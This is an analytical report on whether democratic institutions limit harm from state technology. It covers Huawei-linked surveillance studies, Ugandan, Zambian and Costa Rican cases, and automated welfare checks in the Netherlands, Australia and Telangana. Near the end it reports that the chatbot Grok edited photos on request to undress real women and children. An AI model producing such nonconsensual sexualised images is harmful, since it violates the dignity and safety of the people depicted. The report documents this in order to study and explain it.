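An effect can be statistically significant in autocracies and insignificant in democracies without the two effects being reliably different. Evidence that the regime changes the technology's effect has to come from the difference between the two effects, which corresponds to d in the equation for harm.

Huawei technology's effect on shutdowns clearly differs between autocracies and democracies. At the $250,000 threshold, the difference is 0.434, more than three times its standard error. For monitoring, the difference is 0.070, less than half its standard error, so the data are compatible with Huawei technology increasing monitoring just as much in democracies. The effect on filtering differs clearly only for the larger projects. For arrests, the difference is just significant at the $1 million threshold and not significant at $250,000.

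The *Online Appendix* (Carter and Carter, 2024) tests whether the results depend on the cutoff between autocracy and democracy. When the cutoff was lowered from 0.42 to 0.33, so that more borderline regimes counted as democracies, the effect of $1 million transfers on monitoring was 0.394 in democracies and 0.210 in autocracies. The effect on monitoring was also larger in democracies under a different classification, based on contested elections and the right to vote. With a simpler statistical method, monitoring barely changed in either group. Under all these alternatives, shutdowns rose in autocracies and stayed flat or fell in democracies.

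One plausible explanation is that people notice a shutdown when their phones stop working, so reporters and judges can respond to it, whereas monitoring is secret. Carter and Carter suggest that elected governments find monitoring easier to use partly because it is less conspicuous. If so, institutions that rely on public exposure will protect people least from the kind of surveillance that AI makes cheaper, because software can read millions of posts without anyone noticing. But secret monitoring is also harder for experts to score, and noisy scores would make any real difference between regimes harder to detect.

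The experts may be a source of error, because an expert who sees a government working closely with China might assume that repression has increased. To check this, Carter and Carter repeated the analysis with Chinese development aid, weapons and official finance in place of Huawei transfers, and concluded that these had no similar effect. But five of the 24 estimates in their table are significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about one. In autocracies, for example, monitoring rose by 0.309 after large amounts of Chinese official finance. AidData supplied the figures for both official finance and Huawei transfers, so some of that finance may have paid for Huawei projects, and the result does not prove that the experts were biased.

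They also replaced V-Dem's scores with internet freedom ratings from Freedom House, an American democracy organisation. Autocracies became less free after Huawei transfers. Democracies became slightly freer after transfers of $500,000 or more. With a threshold of $250,000, however, democracies lost about 3.2 points, nearly as many as the 4.1 autocracies lost. The ratings cover only about 300 country-years, and most of the models for democracies had just one year of earlier data to predict from, so neither result for democracies deserves much weight.

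The data may also omit secret contracts, which would put some of Huawei's customers in the comparison group and make the effects look smaller than they were. Carter and Carter therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds. The same error could hide harm in democracies, and their argument rests partly on finding no effect there.

### Which institutions seemed to protect people

Democracies differ a good deal in how well their courts and newspapers work. Carter and Carter used these differences to ask whether Huawei technology had worse effects in weakly constrained democracies than in strongly constrained ones. This tests resilience more directly than comparing democracies with autocracies, because all the governments being compared had won elections.

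For social media monitoring, their estimate was

effect of Huawei transfers = 1.426 − 1.780 × rule of law

V-Dem scores the rule of law from 0 to 1. In a democracy with a score of 0.5, the effect of Huawei transfers is 1.426 − 0.890 = 0.536, far above the average effect in autocracies. The effect reaches zero at a score of about 0.80. The rule of law also reduced the effect on filtering and shutdowns, as did freedom of association, the measure used for civil society. Where journalists faced less harassment, Huawei transfers led to less repression on all four outcomes.

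Legislative checks reduced the effects on shutdowns and monitoring. Free and fair elections clearly reduced only the effect on filtering. This fits the distinction between choosing rulers and constraining them.

These results are only suggestive. Generalized synthetic control cannot handle this kind of question, so the researchers used the simpler method, which they consider less suited to the data. They also tested one institution at a time, although countries with good courts usually have a free press as well. The estimates therefore cannot show which institution provided the protection, a question that Carter and Carter say was beyond the scope of their work.

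The models adjust for income but do not let the effect of Huawei technology vary with it. If rich democracies leave their critics alone for other reasons, that restraint would be wrongly attributed to the rule of law. The measure of press freedom also partly overlaps with the repression that a free press is supposed to prevent, because a government that arrests people for online posts probably harasses journalists as well.

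### Uganda, Zambia and Costa Rica

In 2015 Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, formally received a Huawei Safe City system for the capital, Kampala, with 20 cameras at 10 sites. By 2018 the security services were tracking Bobi Wine, a musician who had become Museveni's leading opponent. They installed spyware on Wine's phone, and the police asked Huawei engineers, who shared an office with them, to help operate it. According to press reports that Carter and Carter cite, the engineers helped the police read encrypted messages and follow Wine's movements. In 2019 the security forces ordered a facial recognition system from Huawei for $126 million.

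Uganda's 1995 constitution guarantees privacy, but the government ignored that guarantee and passed laws in 2010, 2011 and 2022 that gave it more freedom to intercept messages and punish online speech. Citizens and civil society groups condemned these laws but could not stop them.

Enforcing the law against powerful Ugandans can be dangerous, and courts cannot restrain the security forces if soldiers can seize the people who serve court papers. In June 2026 soldiers seized Erias Lukwago, a lawyer and opposition leader, on the morning he was due to serve a summons on the head of the armed forces, Museveni's son. allAfrica's *Is Uganda Returning to its 'Dark Days'?* (2026) reports that the summons concerned a lawsuit by Kizza Besigye, an imprisoned opposition politician, over alleged unlawful detention and threats.

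Under President Edward Lungu, the security forces of Zambia's elected government used Huawei technology against critics. With help from Huawei employees, they intercepted journalists' encrypted messages, tracked the journalists and eventually arrested them. Carter and Carter use Zambia as their main example of an elected government that turned the technology against democracy. The case is consistent with their estimates for weakly constrained democracies, but it was also one of the reasons they looked for that pattern.

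Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei transfers, after Indonesia, Uzbekistan and Cameroon. In 2018 its newly elected president, Carlos Alvarado Quesada, quietly set up a data analysis unit that collected confidential personal information from other government bodies. In 2020 prosecutors raided the president's offices. Senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings, and Alvarado soon disbanded the unit.

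Prosecutors in Costa Rica could search a president's offices, while in Uganda a lawyer could not safely deliver a summons to a general. But the Costa Rican case involved a database of government records, which Alvarado claimed to want for better policy, whereas Uganda's police used spyware on the phone of a rival politician they were following. Carter and Carter also do not report that the Costa Rican unit used Huawei equipment. We therefore do not know whether Costa Rica's prosecutors could have stopped a president who was determined to spy on opponents.

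The Costa Rican case still rules out one simple explanation for the difference between regimes, that democratic leaders do not want such data. The president wanted the data, and the unit collected it. Institutions ended the practice about two years after it began, which limited the harm but did not prevent it.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

The 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, covers trade in facial recognition and related AI systems between 2008 and 2021. The researchers searched company websites and news reports, and had people check each apparent deal. Their main analysis uses the 100 largest economies, which account for 1,488 deals. China was the exporter in 238 of them and the United States in 211.

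Beraja and colleagues call a country a mature democracy if it scores at least 7 on the Polity scale, another widely used measure of democracy, and group all other countries as autocracies and weak democracies. Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18.2 deals per country compared with 8.5 in the other group. They are also richer and buy more of every kind of advanced technology.

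To allow for this, the researchers compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced products, such as robotics, and adjusted for national income and distance. Mature democracies were 3.8 percentage points more likely than autocracies and weak democracies to import a given type of advanced product from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, leaving a difference of only 0.5 points. Autocracies and weak democracies thus bought more surveillance AI than their other purchases would predict, but not more than mature democracies of similar income.

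Compared with its trade in other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, with a standard error of about 10 points. American exports did not favor autocracies and weak democracies in this way.

The timing of purchases suggests that some governments bought the technology in response to unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation in an autocracy or weak democracy, the chance that it imported Chinese surveillance AI in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on which other factors they adjusted for. The standard errors are 4 to 5 points, so the evidence is borderline. Imports were no higher in the years just before or after the unrest. The researchers did not find the pattern in mature democracies, in American AI exports or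 in other advanced Chinese products.

The measure of unrest is very broad, since it counts news reports of demands, threats and investigations as well as protests and violence. The figures are also annual, so they cannot show whether a deal followed the unrest or came a few months before it. Even so, a government that mainly wanted better traffic control would have little reason to buy more surveillance technology in years of protest.

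### Decline and imports as results of the same aim

Beraja and colleagues also examined how election quality changed between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Their index covers factors such as whether the opposition can run without harassment and whether the media are biased. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest had larger declines in election quality (estimate −0.556, standard error 0.209). Mature democracies showed no consistent relationship.

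In an article for the Taipei Times (2024), the researchers describe surveillance imports and institutional decline as the "joint outcome" of a regime's pursuit of political control. They do not conclude that the cameras damaged the elections. A ruler frightened by protests may order cameras, harass the opposition and pressure television stations in the same year. Imports and worse elections would then occur together even if the cameras never worked.

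Two further results support this reading. Autocracies and weak democracies also tended to import more Chinese weapons during unrest, but did not attract more Chinese investment in construction. They seem to have been seeking means of control rather than simply doing more business with China. Election quality also fell by a similar amount (−0.671, standard error 0.360) where such governments imported American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less certain. Features specific to Chinese technology would not explain this decline.

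The equipment may still help rulers stay in power. Only 1 of 21 countries with above-median Chinese AI imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 with lower imports. With only six transitions, different outcomes in one or two countries could change the comparison substantially. Rulers who import surveillance AI may also be the least willing to give up power even without it.

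### What the two studies imply about selection

The two studies seem to disagree about which governments receive the technology. Beraja and colleagues found that China's surveillance AI went disproportionately to less democratic governments, especially those facing unrest. Carter and Carter found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei transfers, after controlling for population, income and existing Chinese aid. They also found that recent coup attempts made no difference.

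The studies' findings differ largely because they cover different products. A cheap telephone network appeals to almost any poor government, and Carter and Carter report that Huawei's equipment can cost up to 30 per cent less than its competitors'. Facial recognition appeals to fewer governments. The studies also differ in what they measure. One uses the value of Huawei projects, while the other records whether a deal took place.

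Democracies and autocracies bought from Huawei at similar rates, but selection could still bias the estimates of repression. Carter and Carter compare autocracies with other autocracies, and the ones that bought may already have been planning a crackdown. Their method can correct for a country that had always followed the common trends more strongly than others, but not for a ruler who decides in one year both to sign a contract and to silence the opposition, except to the extent that recorded protests and repression reveal the decision.

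They tested whether the method accurately predicts repression in the years before a project, and it does. But that test would miss governments that changed their plans in the year of the contract, and the findings on unrest suggest that some do. Repression rose a year or two after the transfer. This delay suggests that the technology caused the rise, since installing a network takes about that long, although a planned crackdown could also take that long to organise.

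Motive and equipment probably both matter. A government that wants to silence its critics buys equipment it thinks will help, and the equipment then lets it do things it could not do before. If so, part of the difference between regimes in the table reflects what rulers wanted, and using the whole difference as an estimate of d would exaggerate how much institutions reduced the harm.

### AI surveillance since 2017 and suppliers outside China

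The data on Huawei projects end in 2017, and governments have bought far more AI surveillance since then. According to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026), the Institute of Development Studies in Britain found that 11 African countries had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese surveillance of public spaces, including AI-enabled cameras and control centres. This is more than the total value of the Huawei projects that AidData recorded in 64 countries, although the two sums measure different things.

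Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) puts Nigeria's share of the spending at more than $470 million. Nigeria and Kenya, which both appear in the study, hold competitive elections, so the buyers are not all dictatorships. The Institute's researchers warn that the systems violate privacy and other freedoms. Spending totals alone cannot show whether courts or newspapers limited the damage in some of these countries. Researchers have not yet repeated the comparison of regimes for this newer equipment.

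Other countries also supply this technology. In Beraja and colleagues' data, before they limited the sample to large economies, China exported 158 "smart city" systems and Germany 124. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on such exports, and Microsoft's covered only sales to police departments. If one country's export law tests buyers' human rights records, the buyers it rejects may therefore turn to a supplier in another country.

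Uganda has already used a supplier other than Huawei. In 2021 its government signed a $257 million deal with Joint Stock Global Security to design and install number plates that let the authorities trace vehicles. In October 2026 a parliamentary committee questioned ministers about the deal, as Kimathi (2026) reports in *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight*. The same ministers praised the police camera network for helping to fight crime.

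The minister Kahinda Otafiire told the committee that the negotiations had excluded key security agencies and that the vehicle-tracking system might not work with existing police cameras, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). The Independent Uganda's *Katumba, Otafiire disagree over functionality of ITMS tracking system* (2026) reports that Otafiire and a fellow minister, Katumba Wamala, gave conflicting accounts of how well the system tracks vehicles. If it works badly, it may do little harm for now, but the reason would be weak state capacity rather than any constraint on the government. An opinion article, *Uganda is tracking its vehicles* (Kisakye, 2026), points out that no law determines who may look at the data. Fixing the technical problems without passing such a law would make the system more useful both for catching thieves and for following the opposition.

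## Automated welfare checks in the Netherlands, Australia and India

Almost all governments that automate welfare checks want to catch fraud and save money. Their reasons for buying surveillance cameras vary much more, which makes it harder to tell how their institutions affected the results. Between 2013 and 2016 the Netherlands, Australia and the Indian state of Telangana each introduced automated welfare checks, and in all three places officials then took money or food from people who were entitled to it. The Netherlands and Australia are rich democracies with independent courts, free newspapers and professional civil services. Telangana also has elections and working courts, but its welfare claimants are far poorer and find it harder to hold officials to account for mistakes. The Dutch and Australian systems still did a great deal of damage for years, so strong institutions do not reliably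 limit harm.

### How each system reached a decision

The Dutch tax authorities, who also pay childcare benefits, adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as partly self-learning, meaning that it revised its risk profiles from experience without a programmer making each change. The model scored how likely each application was to contain errors, and it gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. When it selected parents, officials suspended their benefits and investigated them, although the officials could see only the score and not the reasons for it.

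The model influenced whom officials investigated, but separate rules determined how much a family lost. A missing signature or a late payment towards childcare costs could leave parents owing large sums that they had to pay at once. The tax authorities also had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the operation, which gave them a reason to pursue weak cases. Families chosen at random would also have suffered under these rules, and Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the model.

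Australia's Department of Human Services piloted the scheme known as Robodebt in 2015 and launched it fully in September 2016. It used no machine learning. Australian law bases a benefit on what the person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total each employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The system divided that total evenly among the fortnights, as a Royal Commission, a high-level public inquiry, explained in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, and the person did not explain the difference, the department usually demanded repayment.

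In an example with invented figures, a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The student correctly reports no earnings for those fortnights and so owes nothing. The employer reports A$15,600 for the year, which the system divides by 26 to get A$600 a fortnight. It then wrongly calculates that the student failed to report A$600 in every fortnight on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the supposed overpayment is 0.5 × (600 − 100) = A$250 a fortnight, or A$3,250 in total. A 10 per cent penalty, which the department often added, brings the debt to A$3,575.

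Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, uses machine learning more narrowly, to work out whether records in different databases belong to the same person. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software looks for close matches across up to 30 of them. It then applies simple rules. A family that owns a car, for example, cannot have a food security card, which entitles poor households to subsidised grain.

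Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. The software had wrongly identified her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, as a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the software only if they gave reasons and evidence.

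The sophistication of the software does not reliably predict how much damage it does. Robodebt did arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand, yet it produced 794,000 false or unlawful debts against about 526,000 people, according to the University of Sydney (2023). Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year. After the full launch, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. For welfare checks, it makes more sense to treat C in the equation for harm as the number of people an agency can process than as the sophistication of its software.

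### The warnings Australian officials set aside

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with figures staff worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. Late that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law. In January 2015 an official there strongly advised against the plan.

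In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a paper saying that the plan would need new legislation, and agreed that the departments should develop the plan. When it reached a Cabinet committee in March, the text no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The committee approved it. Civil servants had therefore found the error well before the first mass mailing, but ministers who had not worked on the plan were unlikely to learn of it.

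In December 2016, about three months after the full launch, the media began to run many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, and one about a young man's suicide. Ministers responded by attacking the critics. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that in January 2017 Mark Gladman, a lawyer at the Department of Human Services, told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get outside advice. Instead, the Department of Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law that allowed it.

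The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, was examining the scheme at the time. Officials first supplied only the new opinion. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely said that the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited this finding against critics for the next two years. The weak investigation did more harm than having no investigation, because it gave the government an answer to the press.

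More warnings came in July 2017. A director at the tax office asked the Department of Human Services to "cease and desist" from using the office's data unless the department could give assurances about how it used the data. The barrister Peter Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and a summary of his talk reached the head of the department, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Royal Commission found that public servants went to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings, although research on merit recruitment suggests that career officials have reason to expose politicians' misconduct.

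People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was unlawful, as The Canberra Times recounts. The ruling had little effect beyond that case. Carney (2018), in *Robo-Debt Illegality*, explains that the tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions. When people won, the department corrected their debts but never appealed to the second tier, where decisions were public. It left 220 such rulings unchallenged and kept sending letters. Only about 5 in 10,000 debts ever reached the tribunal, because most people could not find old payslips or assumed that the government must be right.

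The secrecy also made it harder to bring a test case. Claimants had to use up their appeals before going to court, but those who appealed to the tribunal usually won and then had nothing left to challenge. When one woman reached the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero to end the case. It almost did the same in a second case, which continued only because the government refused to pay interest. Carney points out that in 1977, before most of Australia's modern review bodies existed, the High Court had quickly struck down a similar illegality. More places to complain may give an agency more ways to settle complaints quietly. The Australian case fits Niu's worry about administrations that absorb failures before the public hears of them.

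In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services never had it finalised or acted on it. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion in September 2019. Lawyers Weekly reports that the Department of Human Services still took six weeks to tell the Department of Social Services. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages on 19 November 2019, and the Federal Court soon declared that such averages could not establish a debt.

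The Royal Commission came only after voters changed the government in May 2022. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. In July 2023 it reported "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and it referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), that commission's report, found that two of them, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled other officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key statements they had made to investigators were inadmissible in criminal courts.

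### Dutch judges and the SyRI ruling

Tens of thousands of Dutch parents faced false accusations of fraud, and some lost their homes. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often received no answer. The best-known internal warning came in March 2017, when Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. Journalists brought the scandal to public attention in 2018, and that October the tax authorities stopped using nationality to score applications.

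For years the courts made matters worse. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld a strict reading of the law under which parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole benefit. Judicial independence did not protect these parents, because the judges agreed with the tax authorities about the law. A parliamentary committee condemned the affair in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

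Dutch judges acted much more decisively against a separate programme, System Risk Indication (SyRI), which let government agencies combine their data on taxes, benefits, housing and other matters to flag people for fraud investigations. Civil society organisations and a trade union sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated. They found that a law with so few safeguards did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

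The SyRI plaintiffs could challenge the system as a whole, without showing that the software had wronged a particular person, because a published law had created it. The childcare benefits model had no such public legal basis, and for a long time parents, journalists and members of parliament could find out almost nothing about it. The SyRI ruling did not cover it. The two cases suggest that a good court offers much less protection against software that nobody outside the agency knows about.

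### Litigation and reporting in Telangana

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019 without telling the holders. Samagra Vedika did not cause all of these cancellations, since the state began using it for food cards only in 2016, first as a pilot. Officials at first described everyone who lost a card as fraudulent. If any officials warned their superiors about errors, the warnings never became public.

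In India the courts acted before journalists had investigated the system's errors. S. Q. Masood, a social activist, sued on behalf of excluded families, and on 27 April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards in person, as The News Minute reported. By July, 491,899 people had applied for a check and the state had processed 205,734 applications. It approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5 per cent. The government had earlier said that the software assigned a car or house to the wrong person less than 5 per cent of the time.

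The journalists published their investigation in January 2024. They had requested the source code under India's right to information law, but the state refused, saying the software company had rights over it. Amnesty International tried to do its own technical audit but could not get access either. In a summary, it raised concerns about privacy and the right to social security (Amnesty International, 2024).

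The state's IT secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, told the reporters that the older system of personal checks had been opaque and led to corruption. This concern is serious because an official who can correct a computer's mistake can also ask for a bribe. Ranjan's defence of the software's accuracy is less convincing. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that he said Al Jazeera had found a single case of wrongful exclusion. But the state had already restored more than 15,000 cards. South First also reported that the government was using the same software to decide who would receive new cards.

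### The three timelines and the redress so far

| | Netherlands | Australia | Telangana |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | From 2013 | 2015 pilots, then mass notices from September 2016 | From 2016 |
| Internal warning | March 2017 | Late 2014 | None made public |
| Press exposure | 2018 | December 2016 | January 2024, though newspapers covered the 2022 ruling |
| First important ruling | October 2019, Council of State | March 2017, tribunal; November 2019, Federal Court | April 2022, Supreme Court |
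| Shutdown | Nationality dropped in October 2018 | November 2019 | Still in use in January 2024 |
| Compensation | Fixed payments from early 2021 | Refunds from late 2020, further payments in 2022 and from late 2026 | None reported |

According to a government letter to the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, by the end of 2025 the redress agency had assessed all of its more than 69,000 applications except those of some parents whose cases were still open. Every parent recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000. In answers to the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), the government put total payments at more than €1.7 billion and the average at about €40,400, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents. About 60 per cent of them received exactly the minimum, so the other 40 per cent must have received about €56,000 on average.

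The flat minimum pays people quickly without detailed proof, but some parents say it does not cover what they lost and have applied for more. Another 286 applied in April and May 2026, after the deadline, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. Amnesty International objected in 2021 that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination.

Australia first refunded the money it had taken, paying A$746 million to about 381,000 people, just under A$2,000 each on average. It also cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Most of the refunds went out in late 2020. An initial class action added A$112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that this money worked much like interest on the refunds.

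The victims' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024 because the Royal Commission had since uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports roughly 125,000 claimants, which makes an average of about A$3,800 each before any deductions. Claimants who choose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, and those who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. The company that financed the lawsuit has gone to the appeals court over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

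In Telangana, redress has mostly meant a chance to get a food card back. In November 2023 the state's High Court found two women eligible for cards, but they had to wait until the government issued new ones, according to The Reporters' Collective. The state has since issued 561,000 cards in its first large round for more than 11 years, according to *Telangana Launches 5.61 Lakh New Ration Cards in Single-Phase Drive* on the news aggregator Particle.news. That total does not show how many went to families the software had wrongly excluded.

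### Prevention, detection and repair

None of the three governments prevented the harm. These cases are famous because prevention failed, so they do not prove that strong institutions never prevent such harm. Australia had prevented this kind of error for years by having staff contact claimants and employers before they raised a debt. But that safeguard was only an office routine, and the government removed it in a single budget.

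The speed of detection does not separate the strong settings from the weaker one very clearly either. The Australian press exposed Robodebt within about three months of its full launch, but exposure took about five years in the Netherlands, nearly as long as the six years before the Supreme Court stepped in over Telangana. Robodebt was likely exposed sooner because it was so visible. Each week it sent demands for money to thousands of people, many of whom had left the benefits system and knew they owed nothing. By contrast, Dutch officials refused to tell parents what they had done wrong, and Telangana cancelled cards without notice.

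The Australian and Dutch institutions did better once a problem was public, though they were slow. Australia took almost three years to stop Robodebt after the first press reports. India's Supreme Court ordered checks on the results of Telangana's software but did not order a shutdown, and the state was still using the software almost two years later.

The clearest difference is in repair, and the Netherlands' greater wealth does not explain it alone. In Telangana, Bee and her husband could buy up to 12 kilograms of rice a month at 1 rupee a kilogram instead of about 40, so losing the card cost them at most 12 × 39 = 468 rupees a month, or about 39,000 rupees (some $470) over seven years. If all 15,471 households with restored cards had lost as much, full repayment would cost about 608 million rupees, roughly $7.3 million. A state of more than 30 million people can afford that, but nobody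 has reported any such payment.

Political pressure probably explains more of the redress. Dutch parents brought down a cabinet, and the Australian payments grew after a new government opened the files. The A$475 million settlement is more than four times the one reached before the Royal Commission. But redress comes too late for people who have died, and some Australians will be paid more than a decade after their first letter.

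### How many people the Telangana system harmed

Reporting bias makes it impossible to rank the three systems by the amount of harm. Australia can count its unlawful debts because the department kept records of them and a public inquiry could demand documents. In Telangana, the 15,471 restored cards are a lower bound on the number wrongly cancelled. If the approval rate of 7.5 per cent held for everyone who had applied by July 2022, about 37,000 cards were wrongly cancelled. If it held for all 1.9 million cards that the court ordered the state to check, the number would be about 143,000. Each card covers a household, so the higher figure could represent several hundred thousand people, close to the number affected by Robodebt.

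Neither extrapolation is reliable. People who knew they were eligible were more likely to apply for a check, so the rate among applicants would be too high for everyone else. But families who had moved, or who never heard about the order, could not apply. Officials may also have rejected valid claims. When Bee proved that the car belonged to someone else, they told her that her family's income was too high, which was also wrong.

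The same bias affects which systems researchers study. Amnesty International (2026) examines automated risk profiling in countries including Denmark, France and the Netherlands, where researchers can more easily obtain documents or go to court. Governments across India have deleted 24.9 million ration cards since 2020, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years*. Many of these deletions were legitimate, and Telangana's court-ordered check is one of the few indications of how many were mistakes.

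This bias affects the difference in repair less than it affects any count of victims. Restored cards could go unrecorded, and Telangana says it corrected most of its errors, but a national compensation programme would be much harder to miss.

### Staff, budgets and appeals

National institutions only partly determine how much an automated flag harms someone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, draw on a decade of evaluating AI systems in Africa, Asia and Latin America and argue that a risk score is only as useful as the caseworkers, budgets and procedures behind it. In several of their evaluations, the most serious problems were in the agencies that had to act on the results rather than in the model.

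One of their audits covered a system in an unnamed Latin American country that uses 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk. The model predicts which children will enter a state programme that separates them from their families, as about 3 in 1,000 do. The system suggests alerts for the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores, and this group includes 73 per cent of those who are later separated. For every 10,000 children, it flags about 500, of whom about 22 will be separated, and misses 8 others who will be.

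The model's error rate is the same whichever office receives the list, but what happens to the other 478 flagged children depends on that office. If it has enough social workers to visit every family and offer help, most of the false alarms lead to an unnecessary visit. If officials treated a flag as proof of neglect, the same list would do serious harm. If the social workers have time for only 50 visits, they may miss many of the 22.

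Robodebt is the closest thing to an experiment on this point. Australia also matched tax and benefit records before 2015, with the same courts, newspapers and constitution, but a mismatch then only prompted an employee to look into the case. Carney reports that 7 per cent of mismatches used to end in a debt. That low figure probably reflects how many files staff had time to open, so some of the other 93 per cent may also have owed money. The government had identified 866,857 mismatches over three years, or about 289,000 a year, and staff reviewed only about 20,000 a year, which is also 7 per cent. Limited staffing still protected people, because employees concentrated on the largest and most suspicious mismatches and checked them before asking for money.

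Appeals matter in the same way, but a right of appeal protects few people if they must first do the investigation that the agency skipped. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove a debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep them for only six months. Bee needed a charity's help to trace the car's real owner.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems across the Global South in ten years. They blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill, and want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants. Their organisation, Eticas, sells such evaluations and would benefit from that rule. Much of their evidence also comes from audits that outsiders cannot check. For example, the institutions that commissioned the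 audit of the child-risk model never released it.

Scrutiny has also worked outside rich countries. In Buenos Aires, civil society groups went to court over a facial recognition system that the city could legally use only to find fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations showed that the system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared it unconstitutional. The Argentine judges could order an inspection of the software, whereas in Telangana the state withheld the code from journalists and the Supreme Court ordered checks of individual cards.

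Secrecy also explains much of what went wrong in Australia. The tribunal had identified the legal error by March 2017 but did not publish its ruling for other claimants to use. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-tier decisions, opening the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts, and considering a body to audit them. The government accepted 49 of its 57 recommendations in full. Carney believes this will guarantee against another Robodebt, while Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, thinks whether it does depends on the will of the government of the day. The government rejected one proposal outright, which would have made it harder to keep documents secret by labelling them Cabinet papers.

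## The Grok image scandal of January 2026

Selection is less of a problem here than with Huawei's equipment or automated welfare checks, because no government decided to adopt Grok's image editor. Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside his social network, X. In December 2025 xAI enabled it to edit images on request. People in many countries received the feature at about the same time, and some used it to undress real women and children in photographs.

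The case is close to a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers determine who receives a treatment. The capability C was much the same wherever people used the platform X, while institutional resilience R varied widely. But nobody has published figures for the harm in each country, and pressure from some governments changed the feature for users in other countries.

To share a fake nude, someone used to have to put a photograph into a specialised app, generate the picture in private and then post it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok reduced these steps to one. A user replied to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread.

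### How many images Grok produced

The research organisation AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. These figures indicate what people were using the tool for, but not how many people were victims, because some of those pictured may have asked for the images.

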